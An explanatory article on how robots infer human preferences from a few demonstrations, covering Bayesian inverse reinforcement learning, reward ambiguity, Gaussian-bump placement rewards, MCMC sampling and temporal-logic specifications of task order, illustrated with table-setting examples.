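# Preference learning from a few demonstrations: how robots infer the rules behind tasks such as table setting

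## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Preference learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a person shows a robot how to do a task and the robot infers what the person wants. It suits tasks for which people have clear preferences but no easy way to write them down. Setting a table is a common test case because it involves few objects, anyone can judge the result at a glance, and households differ about where the glasses go. A demonstration is one recorded instance of a person doing the task, or a single placement shown to the robot. Few people will set the same table two hundred times, so the robot usually has to learn from a handful of demonstrations.

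Suppose a person puts a vase in the middle of a table where a cup already stands. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use a similar example in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and list some plausible motives. The person may want the vase in the centre of the table, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. If the cup is close by, wanting the vase beside it would explain the placement equally well.

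These rules lead to different placements only when something in the scene changes. Suppose the table is a row of eleven cells, with the vase in the middle cell and the cup next to it. If the cup is at the far end the following evening, a robot that follows the centre rule puts the vase in the middle again, while a robot that follows the cup rule puts it at the far end. Under the "anywhere" rule, both placements are fine. The evidence therefore includes the configuration, meaning where the other objects are when the robot or person places the vase. A second demonstration with the cup in its old position would barely help the robot choose between the centre rule and the cup rule.

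### Copying the motion

A robot can copy what a person did without inferring what the person wanted. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of this approach, a program fits a function from the robot's observations to the demonstrator's movements, much as a regression fits a curve through points. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a close fit doesn't guarantee success, because success depends on whether the demonstrations covered the situations the robot later meets. One demonstration of placing a vase gives the robot an arm path that ends at a point in space. The path doesn't show whether the person chose that point because it was central or because it was near the cup.

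Large neural networks trained on many demonstrations have the same weakness. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Such models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. When the researchers moved the objects, the success rate on one group of tasks fell to zero for two of the three models and to 38% for the third. The gripper tended to go where the object had been during training, and it still closed when the object had been removed.

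Extra practice does not fix this. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues gave a pretrained model a single demonstration of each task and then let it improve by trial and error. On five tasks, average success rose from 38.9% to 88.7%. When they swapped the starting positions of two objects, success dropped to zero on all five, with or without the practice.

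Varied examples help a good deal. LIBERO contains 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout, so the data don't separate what an object is from where it stands. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) moved and rotated every object in simulation, generated new demonstrations to match, and gave their model an explicit list of object positions. On tests that move the objects or change the task, the model averaged 0.55, while six earlier models had scored between 0 and 0.11. Copying can therefore generalise, but the training set held 132,610 generated trajectories, and the method relies on knowing which object each phase of a movement acts on. Singh and Kanjilal assign that object first, then preserve the gripper's motion relative to it in the new layout. Applying this to the vase example would mean deciding beforehand whether the vase's place is relative to the table or to the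 cup, which is the unknown in that example.

The alternative is to infer the rule and work out a fresh motion from it each time.

### Where things go, and in what order

The vase example concerns where an object goes, but other table-setting rules concern the order of steps or constraints that must hold during the task. A bowl that sits on a plate physically has to be placed after the plate, while other orders are customary or accidental. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) observes that if a learner has only seen a teacher put down the dishes before the cutlery, the order could be a social convention or pure coincidence. It recommends that the learner allow for both possibilities while doing the task.

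A person can place only a few objects at once, so a demonstration usually has an order even if the person didn't intend one. Laying four objects one after another, for example, puts each of the six possible pairs in some order. Placement has a similar problem, since every object ends up at some distance from every other, but the robot can examine placement on the finished table. It can't recover the order that way, because the table looks the same whether the forks came first or last.

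For this reason, the two sorts of rule need different mathematics. A score for the arrangement of objects can express a preference about places, but a rule about order has to refer to the history of the task. Shah and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule of this type is called a specification, and it divides ways of doing the task into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

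### The decision problem behind the behaviour

Most work on inferring preferences starts from a model called a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a reward function. A state describes the situation at one moment, here the position of every object. An action is something the robot or person can do in that state, such as putting the vase in a particular cell. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function scores outcomes by how well they match what the person wants. A policy specifies what to do in each state.

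The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. If R(s) is the reward in state s and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, then

V = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Each action also has a value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With only one vase to place, there is one decision, so the value of a cell is the same as its reward. The distinction between value and reward matters when an early choice restricts later ones, as when the vase takes up space that a serving dish will need.

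Regret is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the robot's policy, both computed with the person's true reward function. It is positive if the robot puts the vase in the wrong place, even for a reason that sounds right, and zero if the robot misreads the person's reason but still puts the vase in the right place.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward function as generally the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task. The robot can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes, which the cloned arm path does not allow.

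### Too many rewards explain the same behaviour

In their founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell noted that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. They called this degeneracy; later authors call the problem ill-posed.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any demonstration. If no outcome is better than any other, every way of behaving is optimal, including putting the vase in the middle. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lists constant rewards like this one as one source of ambiguity. Another is scale, which a robot doesn't need to know because doubling every reward changes no decision. The remaining source, which does cause trouble in table setting, is that two substantively different rewards can both make the observed behaviour optimal.

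In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps returning to one state, where its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The reward might lie in the state the expert returns to, or just as well in either of the other two, which the expert reaches through the first. The expert would behave the same way in all three cases.

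One might hope that more data would settle it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes the ambiguity to the input, usually a small and finite set of trajectories, and that is part of the story. It cannot be all of it, because the reward is still not identifiable when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress. A construction set out by Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the reason visible. Take any reward r, which may depend on the action as well as the state, and any function h that attaches a number to each state. Define a new reward

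r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s).

The new reward adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts the same amount for leaving it. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state, which the policy can't change. So the best policy under r is also the best under r′. Because h can be any function, there are infinitely many such rewards.

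This is harmless while the environment stays the same. But the cancellation depends on the original probabilities of what each action leads to. If those change and r′ does not, the two rewards can make different behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust conclude that a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict it under new conditions. This is a more general form of the problem with the vase and the cup, and it makes a good fit a poor reason to trust an inferred reward.

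Demonstrations may be more informative when the conditions differ between them. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can determine an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it act in two environments whose dynamics differ enough. Moving the cup between demonstrations of table setting is a simple version of the same idea.

### Weighing the candidates

If no single reward function follows from the evidence, the robot can keep many and give each a probability. This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The prior, P(R), is the probability the robot gives to a reward function R before it sees any demonstration. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that the person would have produced the demonstrations D if R were what the person wanted. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of R after the demonstrations:

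P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

The denominator is the same for every R, so the robot can compare two candidates using only the product in the numerator. If two rules predict the demonstration equally well, their likelihoods cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities is unchanged from the prior. When a placement suits both the centre and the cup, the robot therefore needs either a prior that favours one of them or a new demonstration that one rule predicts better than the other.

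To compute a likelihood the robot needs a model of how people act on what they want. A model in which people never err would be brittle, since one careless placement would give the true reward a probability of zero. The usual choice makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β Q(s, b)) over every available action b).

Researchers call this the softmax or Boltzmann model. The number β represents confidence in the demonstrator. At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the demonstration carries no information. When β is high, the person almost always takes the best action. With two possible spots, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, the probability of choosing the better spot is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5. For any β above 0, larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones. The robot draws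 strong conclusions from a single placement when β is high, but needs repeated placements when β is low. Since β multiplies the value, doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) therefore fixes the overall size of the reward weights.

Economists reached the same formula from a different starting point. In their version, which Rawat and Rust explain, the person makes no mistakes, but part of each option's value is known to the person and hidden from the observer. If these hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax choices. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that its appeal is largely computational. It can fail in table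 setting. A left-handed person's reach affects every placement in the same direction, so the hidden parts are not independent, and the resulting errors in the model of the person do not average out.

The exponential model does make the zero reward a poor explanation. If all outcomes were equally good, the person would scatter vases over the table at random, so each further vase in the middle is evidence against it. But the model can't detect the function h in the construction above, which adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state and so leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that a whole set of rewards remains whether one models the demonstrator as perfectly optimal, as softly optimal or by the Boltzmann formula. Rawat and Rust show that an observer can always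 use the logarithm of each observed action's probability as the reward, which fits perfectly but amounts to behaviour cloning.

### From inference to action

A robot that keeps a posterior can estimate how much worse it might perform because of what it doesn't know, which a robot that only copies can't do. Brown and colleagues use this estimate to decide when the robot should ask for another demonstration. The robot infers a posterior from the demonstrations so far and computes the best policy for the most probable reward. It then draws many other plausible rewards from the posterior and calculates how much that policy would lose if each were the true one. The robot requests a demonstration where the potential loss is greatest, adds it to its data, and repeats the process until a high-confidence bound on the loss falls below a chosen threshold. Trinh and colleagues use the same reasoning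 to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. If the demonstrations are redundant or ambiguous, the robot remains uncertain and keeps requesting more.

A robot has reason to ask about the rule when a wrong guess could lead it to misplace an object. If the cup stands tomorrow where it stood today, the middle cell satisfies the centre rule, the cup rule and the "anywhere" rule, so the robot can put the vase there without knowing which rule the person holds. If the cup is at the far end, the robot is just as unsure of the rule, but a question is worthwhile because the centre rule and the cup rule now lead to different placements.

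## Inferring where an object should go

To weigh the centre rule against the cup rule, a robot needs a way to write both as reward functions. For their table-setting robot, Brown and colleagues built the reward out of Gaussian bumps. A Gaussian bump is a function of location that peaks at one point and falls away smoothly, at the same rate in every direction. They put one bump on each object, so that it moves when the object moves, and nine more at evenly spaced points fixed to the table. The reward for putting the vase at location x is a weighted sum, with one term for every bump:

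R(x) = w₁ exp(−‖x − c₁‖² / σ₁²) + w₂ exp(−‖x − c₂‖² / σ₂²) + …

Here cᵢ is the centre of bump i, ‖x − cᵢ‖ is the distance from x to that centre, and σᵢ is the bump's width. Every bump has height 1 at its centre, about 0.37 at a distance of one width, and 0.02 at two widths. The robot has to learn the weights wᵢ.

A positive weight on an object means the person wants the new item near it, and a negative weight means the person wants it kept away. An object with a weight close to zero is irrelevant. Weights on the fixed bumps express the same preferences about places. In one of the two experiments, the vase belongs in the centre of the table but not on top of any of the four objects there, so the middle fixed bump needs a positive weight and the objects need negative ones. Without the fixed bumps, the robot could explain the vase's central position only by the objects near it. In the other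 experiment, a spoon belongs in a bowl, so the bowl gets a large positive weight and the six distractor objects get weights close to zero.

### Finding the best spot

In the same row of eleven cells, the reward might have a weight of 0.6 on a bump fixed at cell 6, two cells wide, and −0.4 on a bump centered on the cup, one cell wide. If the cup is in cell 6, the reward is 0.20 in that cell, 0.32 in cells 5 and 7, and 0.21 in cells 4 and 8. The vase should therefore go in cell 5 or 7, as close to the middle as it can get without landing on the cup.

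A real table has no cells, so the robot can't simply check each one. Brown and colleagues use gradient ascent, which starts at some location, works out which direction is uphill, takes a small step that way and repeats until the ground is level. The slope is

∇R(x) = the sum over all bumps of wᵢ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / σᵢ²) × 2(cᵢ − x) / σᵢ².

Each term is an arrow that points towards the centre of its bump if its weight is positive and away if negative. The arrow is longest about 0.7 widths from the centre and shrinks to almost nothing far away.

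This method finds the top of whichever hill it starts on. In the example, a climb from the left ends near cell 5 and a climb from the right ends near cell 7. The two hills are equally high, but a plate in cell 4 with a small negative weight would lower the left one, and a robot that started on the left would then stop at the lower peak. A robot that starts far from every bump may also fail, because the slope there is too slight to follow. The robot therefore climbs from several random starting points and keeps the highest place it reaches. This doesn't guarantee the best spot, but with a dozen or so bumps on one table, the robot is unlikely to miss it by much.

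### Sampling the weights

Four objects and nine fixed bumps give thirteen weights, and the robot can't list every combination and compute its posterior probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead moves from one combination to another, visiting the more probable ones more often.

The softmax formula gives the likelihood of a demonstration, using the reward of each location as that location's value.

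1. Start with any set of weights.
2. Propose a slightly different set.
3. For both sets, multiply the prior by the likelihood of all the demonstrations so far.
4. If the product is higher for the proposed set, move there. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stay put.
5. Record the current set, even if it is the same as last time, and return to step 2.

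Suppose the current weights give a product of 0.30. The robot always accepts a proposal that gives 0.45, and has a 50% chance of accepting one that gives 0.15. If there were only two sets of weights, one twice as probable as the other, the robot would always accept a move to the more probable set and would accept a move back half the time. In the long run it would spend two thirds of its steps at the more probable set and one third at the other, which matches the posterior. The sampler needs only the ratio of the two products, as *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes, so the robot never has to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule.

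Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample weights for a set of grid-world navigation tasks. They require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale. To propose a new set of weights, the sampler goes through them in pairs and shifts 0.01 from one to the other. It takes 10,000 steps, of which Brown and Niekum discard the first 100, because they still depend on the arbitrary starting point, and then keep every twentieth, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. That leaves 495 sets of weights. Larger steps would make the samples less alike, but the sampler would reject more proposals as implausible.

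Keeping the weights small also keeps the rewards small, so a demonstration has little effect unless β is large. In the example with the cup in cell 6, the reward for the best cell is only 0.12 higher than for the middle one. At β = 1 the person would barely favour the best cell, while at β = 50 they would choose it about 400 times as often as the middle one. According to Brown and Niekum, earlier researchers used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. When Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time, the robot's estimates of its own possible loss were reliable with β above 1 and up to 10. At β = 50, the robot treated the random actions as deliberate and often underestimated the loss. They left open how to tune β to a particular person, which is hard to do from two or three placements.

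The prior also affects what the robot infers. Brown and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every set of weights as equally likely before the first demonstration. If thirteen weights have absolute values that add up to 1, only about 0.3% of the possible sets put more than half of the total on a single bump. The rest are blends of many small attractions and aversions. People tend to give simple reasons, such as "in the middle" or "in the bowl", but a uniform prior gives rewards of that kind little probability.

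Once it has the sample, the robot can act on the most probable set of weights, as Brown and colleagues' robot does, or on the average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the average minimises the expected loss. For a single placement, this follows because the reward is a weighted sum, so a spot's reward under the average weights equals its average reward over the whole sample. The best spot under the average weights therefore has the highest expected reward, given the weights the robot still considers possible. The robot can also use the spread of the sample to calculate value-at-risk, the measure of possible loss it uses to decide when to ask for help.

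MCMC is slow when a task has many steps, because the robot must solve a planning problem for every proposal to find out how valuable each action would be. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples the values and works back to the reward, which takes far less computation at each step. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MCMC as still computationally demanding and hard to scale to many dimensions, and replaces the random walk with a direct approximation of the uncertainty about values. Placing one vase requires neither method, because the robot has nothing to plan beyond the placement itself.

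### The vase and the cup

With only three candidate rules, the robot can compute the posterior in a few lines of arithmetic, without sampling. Rule A places the vase in the centre (cell 6), rule B places it one cell to the right of the cup, and rule C allows it anywhere. The robot gives each rule a prior probability of one third.

A person who holds rule A or B puts the vase in the correct cell with probability 0.90 and in each of the other ten cells with probability 0.01. A softmax demonstrator with β = 4.5 behaves this way if the correct cell is worth 1 and the others 0. A person who holds rule C picks each cell with probability 1/11, or about 0.09.

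In the first demonstration, the cup is in cell 5 and the person puts the vase in cell 6. Cell 6 is correct under both A and B, so the likelihoods are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 1.89, gives posteriors of 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The robot now gives "anywhere" very little probability, but it has learned nothing about whether the cup matters.

If the person does exactly the same thing again, each likelihood is squared, giving 0.81, 0.81 and 0.008 for rules A, B and C, and the posteriors become 0.497, 0.497 and 0.005. If the cup is instead in cell 8 the second time and the vase still goes in cell 6, rule B, which predicts cell 9, gives the placement a probability of only 0.01. Multiplying the likelihoods from the two demonstrations then gives 0.81 for A, 0.009 for B and 0.008 for C.

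| Demonstrations | A: centre | B: right of the cup | C: anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in 5, vase in 6 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| The same, twice | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 |
| Cup in 5, then in 8; vase in 6 both times | 0.979 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Only the demonstration with the cup in 8 | 0.899 | 0.010 | 0.091 |

A robot learns more from varied demonstrations than from repeated ones. A hundred repetitions with the cup in cell 5 would leave A and B equally probable, but a single demonstration with the cup in cell 8 makes A ninety times as probable as B. The last row of the table shows that this demonstration alone would have produced most of the shift in probability.

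Repetition still counts against rule C, but how far a robot should trust that evidence depends on whether the second placement was a fresh choice. Someone who leaves the cup where it was and puts the vase back out of habit has not given two independent demonstrations. Brown and Niekum found that frequent repeats of the same action in the same state could distort the likelihood in their grid worlds, and they removed the duplicates. If a robot did the same, the second identical placement would not affect its inference.

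The example also overstates how well small changes distinguish the rules. It makes every wrong cell equally unlikely, so moving the cup by one cell separates the rules as well as moving it by three. But people make small placement errors more often than large ones. If the cup moved only from cell 5 to cell 4, rule B would predict a vase in cell 5, and someone who put it in cell 6 might have been following rule B slightly carelessly. A larger move makes that explanation less likely.

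Research on machine teaching generalizes this idea by studying how a teacher who knows the answer should choose examples for a learner. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that identifies the demonstrator's reward, up to differences that don't affect behaviour. They show that this reduces to the set cover problem, since each demonstration excludes some of the wrong rewards and the teacher wants the fewest demonstrations that together exclude them all. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cites a proof by Amin and Singh that a logarithmic number of demonstrations is enough to resolve the ambiguity if they come from environments that respond differently to the same actions.

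These results depend on a teacher who knows what the learner is unsure about. A person setting a table usually doesn't know this and may never think to move the cup. Brown and colleagues address this by having the robot propose the arrangement and ask where the vase should go.

### What the bumps leave out

The bump model cannot express Rule B. A bump on the cup is highest at the cup and equally high on its left and right, so no weight on it can represent "one cell to the right". The fixed bumps can imitate the rule while the cup stays still, but not once it moves. An engineer could add a bump that always sits one cell to the right of the cup, but only if they thought of the rule beforehand.

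This limitation comes from the choice of features rather than from adding them up. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) calls a weighted sum of preset features a structural bias, which makes sense only if the robot already has all the features it needs. Brown and Niekum's 2017 paper argues, in effect, that a weighted sum does not in principle limit what a model can express, because the features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. Both points are correct. In the table-setting model, the only features are distances to single points.

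The robot therefore can't learn orientation, because the reward depends on where the spoon is and not on which way it points. It could learn to put a fork beside the plate and still lay it crosswise. *Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context* (2012) describes an earlier model, trained to arrange rooms, that includes each object's orientation, along with its distance, angle and height relative to the poses a person might take in the room. Measuring relative to people matters at a table because a fork goes to the diner's left of the plate. That is the opposite direction for the diner on the other side, so adding compass directions to the bumps would get half the places wrong.

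The model fails less obviously on relations among three objects. Suppose the vase belongs halfway between two candles. Two equal positive bumps add up to a peak at the midpoint if the candles are less than about 1.4 bump widths apart. With bumps two cells wide and weights of 0.5, candles two cells apart give a reward of 0.78 at the midpoint and 0.68 at each candle. With the candles six cells apart, the reward is 0.11 at the midpoint and 0.50 at each candle, so the robot would try to put the vase on top of a candle. A robot trained with the candles close together would seem to have learned "between". The model also can't represent a condition, such as "by the cup if there is a plate, otherwise in the centre", because each object contributes the same amount whatever else is on the table.

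The robot can't detect any of this from the posterior, whose probabilities add up to 1 over the rules the robot can consider, whether or not the person's rule is one of them. Brown describes recognising inadequate features as a challenging problem with very few proposed solutions, and how a robot should repair them as an open question. Bumps can express both preferences in the table-setting experiments, so the experiments don't test this weakness.

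One alternative is to replace the bumps with rules written in a spatial logic. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, use rules such as "every can is east of every orange" or "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". These rules can specify direction, apply to whole classes of objects and include "or". The program first lists every rule, up to a set length, that all the demonstrations satisfy. It then places the objects at random many times to estimate how often each rule holds by chance, and keeps a rule only if the probability that all the demonstrations would satisfy it by chance is below 5%. If a quarter of randomly placed objects satisfy a rule and the demonstrations contain six relevant objects, that probability is 0.25⁶, or about 0.0002.

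Applied to the vase, this test works much like the comparison with rule C. The chance of one accidental placement in cell 6 is 1 in 11, which is too high, while the chance of two is 1 in 121, which is low enough. But if the cup stayed in cell 5 both times, "in the centre" and "right of the cup" both pass. The program would then require both at once, which is impossible once the cup moves. If the cup moved between demonstrations, the first step eliminates the cup rule. The logic is richer than the bumps but still needs varied examples. It is also less tolerant of mistakes, since one careless placement can eliminate a correct rule.

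Cuellar and colleagues tested the method with 35 people who packed coloured blocks into a box on a screen. The participants saw eight arrangements that followed twelve rules, made eight of their own with the same patterns, described the patterns in words, and then wrote them in the logic. The program recovered each rule from the demonstrations of at least 74% of participants. Three of the rules appeared in only 3% of the written descriptions, although the program found them in the demonstrations of 74% to 88% of participants, so people evidently show patterns that they don't mention. Participants may have reproduced some of these patterns unintentionally while copying the examples, because the test can only distinguish a pattern from random scatter, not whether it was intended. Still, they generally agreed that an arrangement generated from the inferred rules matched their own, and disagreed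 when it was generated from the rules they had written. The method so far handles only flat rectangles, and its search grows quickly with the number of classes.

Programs can express even more. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent the person's intent as a short piece of Python that reads the scene and produces goals and constraints for a planner. One of their tasks is to put utensils in a pot upright and in order of size, which involves orientation, a comparison between objects and a sequence. Zandonati and colleagues point out that many programs describe the same demonstration, so the search needs a prior that favours some of them to reach a sensible answer. The bump model, with its thirteen weights, excludes most rules a household might have, which is partly why a few placements can be enough to choose among the rest.

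## Inferring order and constraints

The bumps score only the finished table, so a robot needs rules written in linear temporal logic instead to learn about order. According to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), people can write these rules or let a program learn them from examples of good behaviour, and possibly of bad. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) learned the rules from demonstrations. They tried their method, Bayesian specification inference, on people setting a dinner table. A longer version, *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (2023), adds a way to learn from bad examples.

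### Always, eventually and until

The method first turns a demonstration into propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment. A recording of someone laying a fork and a spoon next to a centrepiece might look like this:

| Moment | Fork in place | Spoon in place | Wrists clear of the centrepiece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | true |
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | false | false |
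| 3 | true | true | true |

Linear temporal logic adds operators that refer to time. "Always", written G, means that a proposition holds at every moment. G(wrists clear) is false here, because the person reached too close to the centrepiece at moment 2. "Eventually", written F, means that a proposition holds at some moment, so F(spoon in place) is true. "Until", written U, joins two propositions: "a U b" is true if b becomes true at some point and a holds at every moment before that. The rule that the fork goes down before the spoon becomes

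(not spoon in place) U (fork in place),

and this demonstration satisfies it.

"Eventually" only requires a condition to hold at some point, so F(fork in place) is still true if someone lays the fork and then takes it away. Requiring the fork to stay in place takes "eventually always", which the logic can express but Shah and colleagues' method does not consider.

### Three kinds of clause

The logic allows infinitely many formulas, and most of them would make strange house rules. Shah and colleagues therefore consider only specifications that join three kinds of clause with "and":

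- Constraints that always hold: G(wrists clear of the centrepiece).
- Items that must eventually be in place: (the meal calls for a spoon) → F(spoon in place).
- Pairs that must come in order: (the meal calls for a fork) → ((not spoon in place) U (fork in place)).

The arrow means "if", which lets one specification cover several meals. For example, a dessert spoon belongs on the table only if there is dessert. With eight pieces and one centrepiece, there are 37 places for a clause: one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and 28 for the pairs of pieces. Each pair can be ordered in either direction or left unordered. Learning the specification means deciding which of these clauses to include.

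The template keeps the search manageable. Shah and colleagues compared it with an earlier program that searches formulas from shortest to longest. In a simulated navigation task, the earlier program took 33 minutes to search formulas of up to three clauses and found none of the relevant rules. With five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours. The template method took about 10 minutes on average with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty.

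However, some reasonable rules don't fit the template. A person may not care whether the plates or the cutlery come first, as long as the two don't get mixed up. No list of ordered pairs can express this, because either group may go first. The template also treats each placement as a single event, so it can't require one hand to steady a plate while the other sets down a bowl. *Unified Learning of Temporal Task Structure and Action Timing for Bimanual Robot Manipulation* (2026) handles such cases by inferring how the actions of two hands relate in time. When demonstrations conflict, it searches for a set of relations without contradictions.

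### A prior over orderings

Each "always" and "eventually" clause has a prior probability of 0.8. Orderings also have to be consistent with each other. For example, if the plate precedes the bowl and the bowl precedes the spoon, the spoon can't precede the plate. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for orderings, each a small random program that generates consistent orderings.

The single-chain prior shuffles the pieces and requires everyone to follow the resulting sequence. The sets-of-chains prior also shuffles them, but cuts the sequence after each piece with probability 0.3. Order matters only within each resulting chain. The forest prior builds a collection of trees one piece at a time. Each piece either starts its own tree or goes somewhere below an existing piece. A piece must come before everything below it, but separate branches can proceed in any order.

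| Prior | Example it can express | Possible orderings of eight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | One fixed sequence for the whole table | 40,320 |
| Sets of chains | Plate, then bowl; separately, fork, then spoon | 394,353 |
| Forest | Plate first, then bowl and napkin in either order | 4,782,969 |
| (Every consistent ordering) | | 431,723,379 |

Even the forest prior covers only about 1% of the consistent orderings, because each piece can have only one immediate predecessor. In *TaPeR*, Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026) recorded a task in which people make three cups of coffee in any order and then move the tray that holds them. A forest can require all three cups to be made before the tray is moved only by also fixing the order of the cups, which the task does not require.

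The choice of prior matters most when demonstrations are scarce. In the navigation task, a simulated agent visits numbered points while avoiding threats. When the true rule was to visit four points in a strict sequence, the forest prior came closer to it than the sets-of-chains prior with few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact rule, but the forest prior still had not done so after 30. When only three of five points had to be visited in order, the true rule was among the five best candidates under both priors with ten or more demonstrations. The single-chain prior could not have found that rule, because it assigns zero probability to every specification that leaves some order free.

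### Why a stricter rule gains

The demonstrations in the 2018 paper all show the task done correctly. A specification with no clauses accepts every one of them, and so does one that only requires the fork to be on the table. If the likelihood only measured whether a demonstration follows the rule, correct demonstrations would provide no evidence against a rule that is too permissive.

Shah and colleagues solve this by giving stricter rules a higher likelihood when a demonstration satisfies them. If a specification has N clauses, each either true or false, there are 2ᴺ possible combinations. The method assumes that someone ignoring the rule is equally likely to produce any of them. Someone following the rule always produces the one combination that satisfies every clause, so a demonstration that satisfies them all is 2ᴺ times as likely under the rule as by chance. Each extra clause that a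 demonstration satisfies therefore doubles its likelihood. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who called it the size principle. If a person had a broad category in mind, it would be a coincidence for all their examples to fall within a narrow one.

Suppose a meal needs only a fork and a spoon, and both must be on the table. There are three possible rules for the order: either item can go first, the fork must go first, or the spoon must go first. With the published settings, these rules have prior probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35 under the sets-of-chains prior, and 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08 under the forest prior. If the fork goes first in every demonstration, and a single violation rules out "spoon first", the probability of "fork first" grows as follows.

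| Demonstrations, all fork first | Single chain | Sets of chains | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Without the doubling, the first demonstration would still eliminate the spoon-first rule, but the last two columns would then stay at 0.54 and 0.09. Under the forest prior, free order would remain ten times as probable as "fork first" even after a thousand demonstrations. Shah and colleagues tested a likelihood of this type, which treats all satisfied rules alike, on the strict sequence of four points. It favoured simple, uninformative rules, and its posterior did not narrow with more demonstrations. The doubling likelihood came much closer to the true rule.

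The table also shows how quickly the method can go wrong. A person with no rule will use the same order four times in a row one time in eight if they pick at random, and every time if they act out of steady habit.

Counting clauses also exaggerates the evidence for long sequences. If the plate precedes the small plate and the small plate precedes the bowl, the plate must precede the bowl, yet the method counts this as a third clause and doubles the likelihood again. The three clauses multiply the likelihood by eight, but the factor should be six, because three pieces laid in random order follow a given sequence one time in six. For a chain of eight pieces, the 28 ordered pairs multiply the likelihood by about 268 million, although there are only 40,320 possible sequences. This makes the likelihood more than 6,000 times too high for a single demonstration, and the error compounds with each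 additional one.

### What bad examples add

The 2023 version can also learn from demonstrations that someone has labelled unacceptable, for which the reasoning is reversed. All but one of the 2ᴺ combinations break the rule, so a rule that correctly rejects a bad example gains a factor of 2ᴺ / (2ᴺ − 1), which is 2 for one clause, 1.33 for two and barely more than 1 for twelve. Strictness makes almost no difference among rules that reject the example, but a rule that accepts it is heavily penalized.

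The robot can therefore use bad demonstrations to eliminate rules that are too permissive and good ones to eliminate rules that are too strict. If a person lays the spoon first and calls the result unacceptable, "free order" becomes very improbable, whereas six good demonstrations only made it less likely. But the label applies to the whole demonstration, so if the person also brushed against the centrepiece, the robot can't tell which action made the result unacceptable.

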